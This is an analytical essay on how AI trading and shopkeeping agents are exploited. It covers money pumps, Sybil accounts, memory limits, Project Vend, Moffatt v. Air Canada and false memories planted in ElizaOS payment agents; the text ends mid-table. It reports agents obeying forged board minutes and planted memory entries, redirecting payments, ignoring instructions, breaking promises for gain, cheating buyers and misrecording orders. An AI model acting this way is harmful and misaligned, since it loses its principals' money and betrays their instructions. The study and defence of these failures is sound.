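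These models assume that traders learn the long-run frequencies perfectly, and in the first model the seller has to know how much each buyer can remember. Piccione and Rubinstein call their paper an exploratory exercise and don't claim it is realistic. A seller dealing with thousands of copies of the same AI agent might be able to find its memory window by experiment, which would be much harder with human customers.

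Piccione and Rubinstein also found that, with a short memory, it can be better to remember your own moves than the other side's. Suppose a player tries to guess the next number in 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and can remember only one thing. If he remembers the last number, he will be right half of the time. If he remembers his last guess and always switches, he can be right 75 percent of the time, because his guesses help him keep his place in the pattern. But if he starts with the wrong guess, he will be right only 25 percent of the time. The agent in the ring is better off in this respect, because its past holdings are an exact record of where it has been.

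A trader can also lose money by relying on someone else's experience. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who decide whether to buy a lottery by looking at one person who already bought it, and who buy if that person's experience was good. Suppose a $5 ticket pays $10 three times in ten. Buyers lose $2 on average, but three in ten newcomers will meet a winner and buy a ticket. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people through speculative trade in an asset that has no value of its own. An AI agent that searches its memory store and acts on the single best match would follow a similar rule, although the buyers in the paper haven't forgotten their own trades.

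### How much agents with memory stores retain

A memory window drops everything beyond a certain point, but the memory stores of real agents tend to be patchy, keeping some old entries and losing some recent ones. Most tests of these stores consist of questions about long conversations. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) identifies MemoryArena as the benchmark closest to testing whether agents act on what they remember, because its tasks depend on each other across sessions. But MemoryArena measures what the agent retrieves and does not show why the agent fails to use it.

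Benchmark scores suggest that agents forget a lot. *Multi-Layered Memory Architectures for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its system retained 56.9 percent of the information in one benchmark after six periods, compared with 48.25 percent for an earlier system. The newer system also had a false memory rate of 5.1 percent, and an agent with false memories might refuse an honest offer because of a trade that never happened.

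*RPMem* (2026) tested how well agents follow a user's preference as more conversation comes between it and the question. As that distance grew, the accuracy of a memory system called LightMem fell from 81.3 to 73.5 percent, while the accuracy of RPMem, which learns to store its memory in parameters, rose from 69.8 to 74.8 percent. At the longest distance, both systems got about one in four answers wrong.

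In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested whether agents use what they remember. In their benchmark, a user tells the agent something in one session, such as an agreed refund, and the agent has to act on it in a later one. Agents with a memory store succeeded between 55 and 100 percent of the time, while agents without one never did. Each story ran for only four to six sessions, so these results don't show what would happen after months of trading.

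Sometimes the user changed the information along the way, and the agent had to act on the latest version. Agents did poorly with a store that searches for similar text, succeeding 30 to 95 percent of the time depending on the model, because it returned old and new values together without marking which was newer. Agents succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time with stores that overwrite old facts or rewrite a summary after each session.

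For a money pump, though, overwriting is a serious problem. When the agent swaps option 1 for option 2, such a store may replace "holds option 1" with "holds option 2", which erases the fact the agent needs to recognise the cycle. A store that easily passes this benchmark could therefore have a memory window of zero. To avoid this, the agent should record what it gave up as a separate fact that later trades don't change.

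Cost is only a minor obstacle to giving an agent memory across sessions. The most expensive method Mishra and Mishra tried was rereading the full transcripts of earlier sessions, which added less than a tenth of a cent per session in their simplest customer support tasks. At that price, rereading would pay for itself if it blocked one $1 trade in every 1,250 sessions. The cost would rise as the history grew, but a list of the options the agent had given up would stay short.

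The agents often failed to act on information they had. In 55 cases, the search returned the latest value and the agent could see it, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true number is probably a little higher than 30, because the checking program missed some cases in which the agent had used the value in a different format. The main tests used GPT-4.1, its smaller version and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are no longer among the strongest models, but a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5 found the same pattern.

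Suppose the agent in the ring of twelve has a complete list of what it gave up, but acts on it only 55 percent of the time. It pays $11 on the first lap, as before. From then on it accepts 45 percent of the offers it should refuse, so it makes 0.8 more trades on average before it refuses one. It loses about $12 in total, whereas with a perfect memory of only its last eight holdings it would lose $12 on every lap.

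But this assumes that the dealer gives up after one refusal. If he repeats the offer and the agent's lapses are independent, the agent has only a 5 percent chance of refusing five times in a row. A short program that checks every payment against the list would refuse every time.

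## One exploiter trading under many names

To refuse a trade that completes a circle, an agent has to know what it has given up, but not who is making the offer. A designer might still organise a purchasing agent's memory by counterparty, keeping a separate file on each one. This works against an exploiter who trades under his own name, because his file shows that he took contract A from the agent and is now offering it back for another fee. He can get round it by opening accounts under other names.

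### Three fair trades

Suppose he trades as Ash on Monday, Birch on Tuesday and Cedar on Wednesday. The agent holds contract A and has the professor's preferences.

| Day | Trade | File on the counterparty | Record of the agent's own holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A and $20 to Ash for C | Ash: one swap, for a contract the agent preferred | A, C; $20 paid |
| Tuesday | C and $20 to Birch for B | Birch: one swap, for a contract the agent preferred | A, C, B; $40 paid |
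| Wednesday | B and $20 to Cedar for A | Cedar: one swap, for a contract the agent preferred | A, C, B, A; $60 paid |

When Cedar makes his offer, the agent looks for a file on Cedar and finds nothing. The agent could find the circle by merging the three files and sorting the trades by date, but no single file gives it a reason to do so. If the agent instead keeps a record of its own holdings, A is already on the list when Cedar offers it back, so the agent refuses and loses $40 instead of $60.

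Now suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar are three people who have never met. Ash has C and wants A, Birch has B and wants C, and Cedar has a contract on the same terms as A and wants B. Each asks the agent for $20 to swap. The agent makes the same trades and loses the same $60, although nobody planned it. All three now have what they wanted, and the agent has paid them for a three-way swap that a broker would have charged them to arrange.

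An agent that checks whether its counterparties share an owner would find that they do in the dean's case but not in the strangers' case. Its principal loses $60 either way, because the agent's own preferences create the circle of trades. Common ownership matters if she wants to ban somebody or get her money back.

### The same pump on two hundred sessions

The dean can also keep a single name and exploit the agent's many separate sessions. Suppose a firm has 200 branches, each with its own contract on A's terms and its own session of the same purchasing agent. The sessions have the same instructions, and therefore the same cyclic preferences, but they share no memory. Once the dean finds a circle of trades that works on one session, he can expect it to work on the others.

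If each session keeps a perfect record of its own holdings, the dean sells it C for $20 and B for another $20, but it refuses A, so he collects $40 from each session and $8,000 from the firm. If the sessions instead keep only files on counterparties, he can complete the cycle in each session by using three names, collecting $60 per session and $12,000 in total. Repeating the cycle under the same names would put the same trade in each file twice, which a careful agent might notice, so he would do better to use three new names.

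The firm could have the first session that refuses A write a note for the others, saying that their preferences run in a circle and that they should stay with A. If the sessions run one after another, the other 199 will decline the opening offer and the firm will lose only $40. But if all 200 start at the same time, there will be no note to read, so the firm needs a running total of swap fees that covers every session and is updated before each payment leaves the account. With a shared limit of $100, the dean can collect at most $100, whereas a separate $100 limit for each session would still let him collect $8,000, because no session would reach its limit.

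The dean can also spread one cycle of trades over three branches. Suppose the Leeds branch holds A, York holds C and Hull holds B. Leeds pays $20 to swap A for C, York pays $20 to swap C for B, and Hull pays $20 to swap B for A. In each session the agent made one trade it preferred, and its record of holdings shows no return to an earlier contract. The firm still has one contract of each kind, as it did at the start, but it is $60 poorer. The branches could have made the same exchange among themselves for free.

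So the firm, which owns the money, has to keep a single record of the holdings and fees of all its sessions. The drawback is that a large firm often gives up things in one place that it needs in another. If Leeds sells some spare desks a week before Hull buys desks, a firm-wide check would block the purchase or at least flag it for an explanation. Sometimes both trades will have been reasonable because moving the desks would have cost more than the desks themselves. A shared record also means that one forged entry can mislead all 200 sessions instead of one.

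### Why an agent can't count its counterparties

Computer scientists call the dean's use of several accounts a Sybil attack. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks. These networks often keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers, so that no single stranger can lose or alter it. This protection fails if one person poses as all of the strangers.

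Douceur considers how a computer could tell whether two identities belong to different owners. It can ask a trusted agency, run a test itself, or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones. The test has to be a task that two computers can do and one cannot, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. But a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest one can pass as ten participants. And if the tests take place at different times, a single participant can pass as any number, because it can finish each puzzle before starting the next. Vouching makes this worse, because an attacker with enough accepted identities to meet the required number of vouchers can use them to vouch for any number of new ones.

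Ash, Birch and Cedar turn up on different days, so the agent could not use a test of this kind to find out whether they are the same person. Douceur concludes that such attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions.

People already use multiple accounts to manipulate the reputations of AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines agents' ratings under ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains. In one breakdown, 81 percent of the validly registered agents that offered a service had feedback that the researchers attributed to Sybil accounts. For agents that also had other feedback, removing the suspicious ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points.

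Credentials don't necessarily help. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists as one threat a swarm of agent identities that are each valid but all controlled by one adversary. A credential can show that Cedar is a properly registered agent without showing whether he is also trading as Ash.

### Cheap names and the price of being new

People usually discipline a stranger by remembering what he did and telling others, but this fails if he can return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) found in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that quite a lot of cooperation is still possible when anyone can freely change names, but newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation.

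In the model from the 1999 version of Friedman and Resnick's article, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two cheaters get nothing, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points and leaves the other with −1. Everyone can look up the history of any name. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. If names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cheating any cheater in the next round, but if new names are free, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

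Veterans can deter players from cheating and returning under new names by cheating newcomers in some rounds, while the newcomers cooperate anyway. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, and someone gains 1 point by cheating once, then returns under a new name. If veterans are cheating newcomers in that round, she has a nine-in-ten chance of meeting a veteran and getting −1 instead of 1. She has a one-in-ten chance of meeting another newcomer, in which case she misses the chance to cheat him and loses 1 point. Her average loss in such a round is 1.9 points, or 1.71 after allowing for the one-in-ten chance that she has left by then. To cancel her gain, veterans have to cheat newcomers in at least 1/1.71, or about 58 percent, of the rounds.

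This lowers the average player's payoff by about half a point over a stay of ten rounds, in which full cooperation would have earned 10. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do significantly better. Newcomers could be treated better if everyone agreed to stop cooperating whenever anybody cheated, but then one mistake or one troublemaker would end cooperation for everyone. So if cheats can come back as newcomers, newcomers have to be treated worse than veterans, or punishment won't deter cheating.

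Real communities put newcomers at a disadvantage. At the time of the article, eBay sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods but ship to an established buyer at once. People trading cards for the game Magic expected the person without a reputation to send their cards first.

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents that sell services under names they can abandon. The seller compares the future income from its good name with what it could take by cheating once and starting again. A better reputation makes the name more valuable, but it also brings in more business, which increases the amount the seller could take by cheating. A reputation is therefore a weak safeguard when a seller can rebuild one quickly.

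All of this assumes someone can recognise the misconduct. In the split circle, Ash, Birch and Cedar each deliver what they promised at the price they quoted. Their ratings would be excellent, so the dean would have no reason to change his names. He could pay a newcomer's dues once for each account and keep trading for years.

### Sellers that started again with a clean record

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested what language-model agents do when they can take a new name for free. They simulated a market in which ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, and ran it five times under each set of rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now well behind the strongest models, played every buyer and seller.

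A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Buyers found out the quality only after paying. A seller who passed off a low-quality product as high-quality made $6 instead of the $4 from an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers rated each purchase with a thumbs up or down, and everyone could see a seller's totals. From a certain round on, a seller could re-enter the market with a fresh reputation.

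Sellers re-entered 10.6 times per run on average, or about once each. The researchers also interviewed the sellers in every round, and the sellers kept no memory of the interviews. One question asked them to imagine that they had many bad reviews for fraud and could start again with a clean record. Sellers chose to do so in 63.4 percent of the answers. Because the question was hypothetical, the count of actual re-entries is better evidence of how the agents behave.

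Re-entering did not help the sellers. The buyers had so much money that they bought everything on sale, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's sales. The instructions allowed only one action per round, so a seller who re-entered apparently gave up that round's sales. The sellers may have re-entered because their instructions told them that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a stake, called a warrant. A seller who advertised high quality could put up $8, and a buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and take the stake. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. Cheating on a warranted product therefore earns less than honesty if more than one in four cheated buyers challenge the claim.

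With warrants, sales of counterfeits (low-quality products advertised as high quality) fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. But warrants hardly helped when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war, with 8.0 counterfeits per run compared with 9.8 without warrants. The results also varied widely. In the runs with interviews, which had no warrants either, sellers listed 131.6 counterfeits per run. Stakes reduced cheating in this experiment, but it is unclear whether they reduced re-entry, because Lei and colleagues do not report how often sellers re-entered when warrants were available.

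A stake has one advantage over a rating because the seller loses it immediately and can't escape the loss by changing names. It wouldn't stop the dean's circle, though, because he makes no false claims. The agent would have to ask him for a stake on some other claim, such as having no connection with anyone else it traded with that week, and someone would have to be able to prove it if he lied.

### What a single agent can do

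The agent can track its own position, make it expensive to be a newcomer, or demand proof of identity.

Tracking the agent's own position works against both the three accounts and the three strangers, and it requires nothing of newcomers. An honest Cedar will sometimes lose a sale because of the agent's trades with other people, but he can sell his contract to someone else. The agent still detects the circle late, as it did in the ring of twelve. Its record also doesn't protect it from a seller who delivers shoddy goods, so it still needs some information about whom it is dealing with.

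An entry fee has to exceed what an exploiter can earn under one name. If the agent charged each new counterparty $21, the dean would lose $1 on every $20 swap he made under a new name, but an honest stranger asking the same price would lose $1 too. A one-off fee also deters less as the number of sessions grows. Ash could pay $21 once and then collect $20 from each of the firm's 200 sessions, or $4,000. A refundable deposit would be easier on honest traders, but the dean would get his back too, since he has broken no rule.

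Friedman and Resnick point out that fees are also a problem because people differ in how much money matters to them. Suppose a rich player cares about a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor one does. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a fee would have to be about 111 points to deter the rich player from cheating for 1 point. A poor player could earn at most 10 points in an average stay, so he wouldn't join.

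The agent could instead limit how much it trades with newcomers. A limit of one swap per new name would not hinder the dean, who uses each name once per lap. The agent would have to limit its total trade with newcomers, for instance to one swap a month. That would restrict the dean to $20 a month, at least until his accounts were old enough to count as established. But the agent would also lose the gains from good offers by honest newcomers it turned away.

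A less crude method is to trust newcomers according to who already deals with them. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests this on records of 66 million payments by AI agents, with a median size of one cent. Its system rates an unfamiliar seller by tracing payments from the sellers a buyer already uses, through those sellers' other customers, to the newcomer. An attacker can't earn a good rating just by paying himself, because he has to spend money at sellers the buyer already trusts. In simulations with 813 buyers, manipulating a rating this way cost 20 percent of the buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9 percent for a common method that just counts shared customers.

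This system gives no rating to an honest seller who shares no customers with the buyer, and a buyer with no history can't use it. It also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses. The dean breaks this assumption on Monday, when the agent buys C from Ash. His other accounts can then pay Ash, Birch and Cedar, which would make Birch and Cedar look like sellers whom Ash's other customers use. The payments would cost him only the transaction fees, because he owns the accounts on both sides.

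Proof of identity deals with split accounts more directly, if it shows who is ultimately behind each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a reputation system ignore multiple endorsements that trace back to the same principal. Similarly, an agent that knew Ash, Birch and Cedar all belonged to the dean could treat them as a single counterparty, and its record of his trades would then show that they formed a circle.

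Proving identity burdens an honest newcomer with paperwork, delay and loss of privacy. Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to avoid most of the loss of privacy. A trusted intermediary would certify one pseudonym per person for each marketplace, signing it cryptographically without learning what it is. In their analogy, the applicant seals the name in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and the intermediary signs the outside, which copies the signature onto the paper inside. The applicant could then trade anonymously but not as two people, unless he borrowed a friend's identity to get a second certificate. No certificate would stop three honest strangers from completing the cycle of trades between them.

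Identity checks may also work against the agent if sellers demand them in return. If a certificate showed that all 200 sessions belong to one firm, the dean could infer that a circle he has found in Leeds will probably work in Hull. The firm would therefore want its sessions to share one record but appear to outsiders as 200 unrelated buyers.

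## Anthropic's shopkeeping agent and the rules it did not keep

A record of past holdings stops the dean only if the agent acts on it. In 2025, an AI agent running a real shop announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then went back to offering them within days. It didn't lose money to a money pump in the strict sense, because nobody led it through a circle of trades back to the goods it started with. But if an agent can't keep a rule against discount codes, it probably can't keep a rule against swapping A for C either.

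### The first month

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up the shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge, some baskets and a checkout iPad for about a month under the name Claudius. It was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It could search the web, email Andon Labs to request restocking, change prices, and talk to customers on Slack. Because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, it also had tools for keeping notes, which it could use to record rules.

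The customers, mostly Anthropic employees, talked Claudius into giving out numerous discount codes, and many other customers then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of chips, a tungsten cube and other items. It also bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off, and one of them asked whether this was wise when 99 percent of its customers were Anthropic employees. If employees spend about as much per person as other customers, the discount cuts the shop's revenue by 24.75 percent. The shop also loses money on anything with a markup below a third. For example, a drink that costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.40 brings in $1.80 after the discount.

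Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

### Forgetting the rule or giving way

Claudius may have issued the new codes in a session that had no record of its plan. Or it may have had the record and given in when customers asked. A better memory store would help only in the first case. Anthropic does not report whether Claudius wrote the plan in its notes. The company describes learning and memory as substantial challenges in this phase, but also speculates that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests.

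Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) has better evidence about the cause. It covers seven vending machines at several companies, with six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. One common mistake was giving discounts "while being explicitly instructed not to". An operator's instructions usually stay in the model's context on every call, so these agents probably had the rule and broke it anyway.

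Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on track. The agent already had this goal, so the reminder probably made it give the goal more weight relative to the customer's latest request.

Forgetting is a better explanation for some of the false information that agents gave customers about their orders. Andon Labs says this can happen when the correct information no longer fits in the context window, or when the agent forgets to check with a tool.

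In the most striking loss, which did not involve forgetting, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a Happy Hour and sold every item for $1, including $50 store credits. A customer the report calls Ben asked for 1,000 of the credits for $1,000. The agent first recorded this as $1,000 of credit, which would have been a fair price, but Ben corrected it and got $50,000. Moments later, the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. After $13 of other orders, he had $48,987 left. If the agent had kept accepting credit as payment for more credit, he could have repeatedly multiplied his balance by fifty.

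The agent did keep one rule throughout the exchange, a customer's request to put scores for trust and business in every message. Unlike full prices, which every customer had a reason to argue against, the scores gave nobody a reason to object.

When someone questioned whether the Happy Hour made financial sense, the agent calculated that the orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and had brought in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Filling them would have caused a huge loss, so an agent that keeps its commitments also needs a way to cancel them.

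### Customer records, procedures and a supervisor

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave Claudius a database of customers, suppliers and orders, an inventory that showed the purchase price of each item, and a tool for setting itself reminders. It also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour's rules included approving all financial decisions and allowing no prices below a 50 percent margin.

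Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. After Seymour's arrival, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Seymour denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. On a $10 item, the shop gives up $2.50 with a 25 percent discount and $10 with a full refund, so it may have lost more on refunds than it saved on discounts.

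Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Seymour also made mistakes with numbers. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

A simple procedure seems to have helped more. Anthropic prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. This one worked more like a plan that the agent rereads when it is most likely to abandon it, since it stored nothing about past sales.

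The effect of any single change is hard to isolate because Anthropic kept changing the set-up throughout, with no clear boundary between the phases, and because employees got tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

### Forged board notes in a newsroom

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break both versions of the shop. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes the three-week trial, which began in mid-November. The news site To Vima carries the text. The older version, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was strict at first. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded Claudius over hours and more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then declared a free-for-all, meant to last one day.

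Her colleague Rob Barry then told Claudius that it was breaking a *Journal* rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and had to stop charging. He had made up the rule, but Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, all of which people got for free. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, possibly because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

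After a week, Anthropic replaced this version with one that used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as chief executive. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused to lower its prices. Long then produced a PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation devoted to employees' fun. She added forged minutes of a meeting in which the board suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit vending. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

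Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up, making it easier to lose track of its goals. This could explain how 140 messages about a Soviet vending machine wore it down. It explains the board minutes less well, because an agent could remember the pricing rule and still believe that the board had changed it. Claudius needed to know who was allowed to change the rule and how to check that the change came from them. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) considers a similar question about chats with several participants.

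### What happened to the shopkeepers in 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes Andon Market, where an agent called Luna started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Its early mistakes included mishandling employees' schedules and placing large unnecessary orders. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the shop was open in April and that Luna was in charge of pricing, inventory and hiring.

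In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June on a test that resembles the newsroom trial. About 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead, with the names of senior staff and instructions to treat a request as officially approved, but Vendo refused.

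The letter doesn't show that Vendo would have kept its prices up after reading the forged minutes. Staff had been asking Vendo for firearms and marijuana, and Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson took its refusal to be about illegal goods. Claudius had also refused orders for sensitive items in its first month, while it was giving away tungsten cubes.

Vendo's records were unreliable. Faced with dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then rushed to order everything the night before the conference. A later session that relied on those notes would have had no reason to order the missing items. Petersson said the original vending machine was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring, but Lichtenberg gives no sales figures to support this.

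### What better memory would have cured

| Failure | What the agent lacked | Would better memory have cured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling customers the wrong status of an order | The current facts | Yes, if its notes were accurate |
| Selling metal cubes below cost | The purchase price when it quoted | Largely, and the new inventory showed it |
| Bringing back discount codes | Either a record of the plan or the firmness to keep it | Perhaps |
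| Giving discounts against explicit instructions | Firmness with customers | No |
| Selling $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Judgement | No |
| Accepting the forged board minutes | A way to check who could change the rules | Only with a record of who had that authority |

The test for node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump would also show whether Claudius forgot the plan to end discount codes. Andon Labs could put the plan in front of Claudius in every session and count the codes it gave out. If Claudius gave out none, it had probably forgotten the plan before, but if it gave out as many as it used to, forgetting wasn't the problem.

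### Do language models keep their word?

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tests whether models can keep commitments over long interactions, using interactive stories rather than shops. The model narrates a story and has to stay consistent with established facts and plot commitments. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best of the six models tested, with 42 percent of its stories surviving 20 turns. If a story is equally likely to fail at every turn, the failure rate is about 4 percent per turn. A short test could easily miss a rate that low, but only about one story in a hundred would survive 100 turns.

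Between 40 and 68 percent of the failures were conflicts with established facts. This suggests that narrators often lose track of facts, and a good record might help them. But a shopkeeper also faces customers who profit whenever it breaks a rule, so more of its failures may come from giving in to them. GPT-5.2 is also no longer among the strongest models.

An agent can also make a promise that it could never have kept. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies this problem. On April 1, 2025, for example, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Remembering this promise would not have helped Claudius keep it, because it had no body.

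*Empty Commitments* also cites two 2026 studies of promises that agents could have kept. Shin found that agents agree to instructions about how to carry out a task and then break them. Shi and colleagues found that models in strategic settings break public promises when doing so benefits them. Even a perfect memory would not stop an agent from breaking promises for gain, and it might help the agent pick the promises most worth breaking.

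### Deals that take more than one session

Keeping commitments protects an agent from being exploited and also lets it make deals in which one side acts now and the other acts later. In the second phase of Project Vend, an engineer asked Claudius to fix a price for onions that he would buy in January. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay him the difference, so at 80 cents it would owe him $60. If the price was lower, he would pay the shop the difference.

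If the January session has no record of the contract and the price has risen to 80 cents, the session has no reason to pay the engineer the $60 he demands. If the engineer expects this, he has no reason to sign in November, because he would be promising to pay if the price fell and would get nothing if it rose.

The two agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Seymour then cancelled the plan. Pre-orders, store credit, warranties and refunds work in much the same way but are legal. In the first month, a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. To earn the $85 difference, Claudius had to find the request in a later session, order the drinks and tell the customer.

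Unreliable promises can also lose honest sales. Suppose an airline charges $1,600 for a ticket and promises to refund $600 after the trip. The trip is worth $1,200 to a passenger, so she would gladly buy it at the net price of $1,000. If she thinks the airline is only 50% likely to pay the refund, she expects to pay $1,300 and doesn't buy. She will buy only if she thinks the chance of a refund is at least two in three. The airline loses a sale that both sides wanted, although nobody tried to cheat. Paying the refund requires the same ability as resolute choice, because the later session has to pay out $600 when it already has the passenger's money.

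### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The law may hold a principal to a statement that its agent has forgotten. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, began when Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after their grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that they could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought return flights from Vancouver to Toronto and applied well within that time. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

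Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", but the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

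The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, which consisted of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The individual fares, taxes and charges in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88, so Moffatt seems to have received $20 too little.)

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, not a contract made by the chatbot. This means roughly that the airline had carelessly given a customer wrong information, and that the customer had reasonably relied on it and lost money. One customer ordered a $1 Tesla Cybertruck during the Happy Hour, and would have trouble showing that it was reasonable to rely on the agent's word. Relying on a normal-sounding refund policy would be easier to justify. If Claudius had told a customer that they could return a tungsten cube within 90 days, it might refuse the return in a later session with no record of this, but the customer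 could still take a screenshot to a tribunal.

Air Canada's poor evidence also hurt it on the amount. Moffatt said that an employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. The airline denied all the claims in general terms but gave no other figure, so the tribunal accepted $380. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff without providing a copy. A firm that lets an agent make promises therefore has its own reasons to keep a record of them. The agent can look up what the firm owes in later sessions, and the firm has evidence for a tribunal if a customer produces a screenshot of a promise the agent never made.

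## False records planted in the memory of a payment agent

A firm that records its agent's promises has to control who can add to the record. If the agent pays every debt listed in its memory store, anyone who can plant a false promise there can collect money. The journalists who showed Claudius forged board minutes had to persuade it in a chat, but a promise planted in memory can take effect weeks later, after the forger has left.

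Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested how well false records planted in memory work against agents that hold cryptocurrency. They used ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building these agents. Bots built with it manage more than $25 million.

### A chat on one platform, a payment on another

An ElizaOS agent can post on social media, talk to many people at once and send payments from a wallet. A separate program holds the wallet's private key, so the language model never sees it, and this protection held up in the tests. But the model still decides when to pay, how much and to whom, so anyone who can mislead it can spend the money without the key.

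The researchers started with prompt injection, which means putting an instruction into something the agent reads, such as a web page or message, and hoping the model will follow it. A stranger replied to the agent on X and asked for 0.001 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and the agent sent it. The attack worked on a test network and then with real money. The researchers stopped it by marking all outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in that text.

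This defence failed once the agent's memory contained a precedent. ElizaOS keeps its conversations with every user, on every platform, in one database, and gives the model the most recent part each time. If the owner had just made a genuine payment through another channel, the agent would grant a stranger's request on X even without any forged records, apparently because the request resembled something it had done before.

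The researchers then planted a false entry in the agent's memory during a chat on Discord, a group messaging service, and the agent's reply gave no sign that anything was wrong. Later, a user on X who had no part in that chat asked the agent to send 0.001 ether to a particular address, and the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead. The payment was on the test network, so nobody lost money, but the agent would have chosen the recipient the same way with real funds. In another test, the researchers wrote a false entry straight into an agent's database, and this also redirected a payment.

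Shared memory is one of the framework's attractions. Online groups that vote on how to spend common funds use such agents to remind members of past decisions. But when memory is shared, one conversation can affect everyone's payments. The firm with 200 branches and one shared record faces the same risk.

### How often agents acted on false memories

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark with 166 tasks and 685 attacks. The tasks include transferring and trading cryptocurrency and voting on a group's proposals. The main comparison used the 135 multi-step tasks and the 564 attacks on them. Each attack came in two versions with the same core text, one as a prompt injection and one as an entry in the agent's memory. The researchers ran four models under three sets of instructions: a plain one, one that warned about risky memories, and one that required the user's confirmation before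 any payment. The table averages the results across the three sets of instructions.

| Model | Attacks that worked as false memories | Attacks that worked as prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
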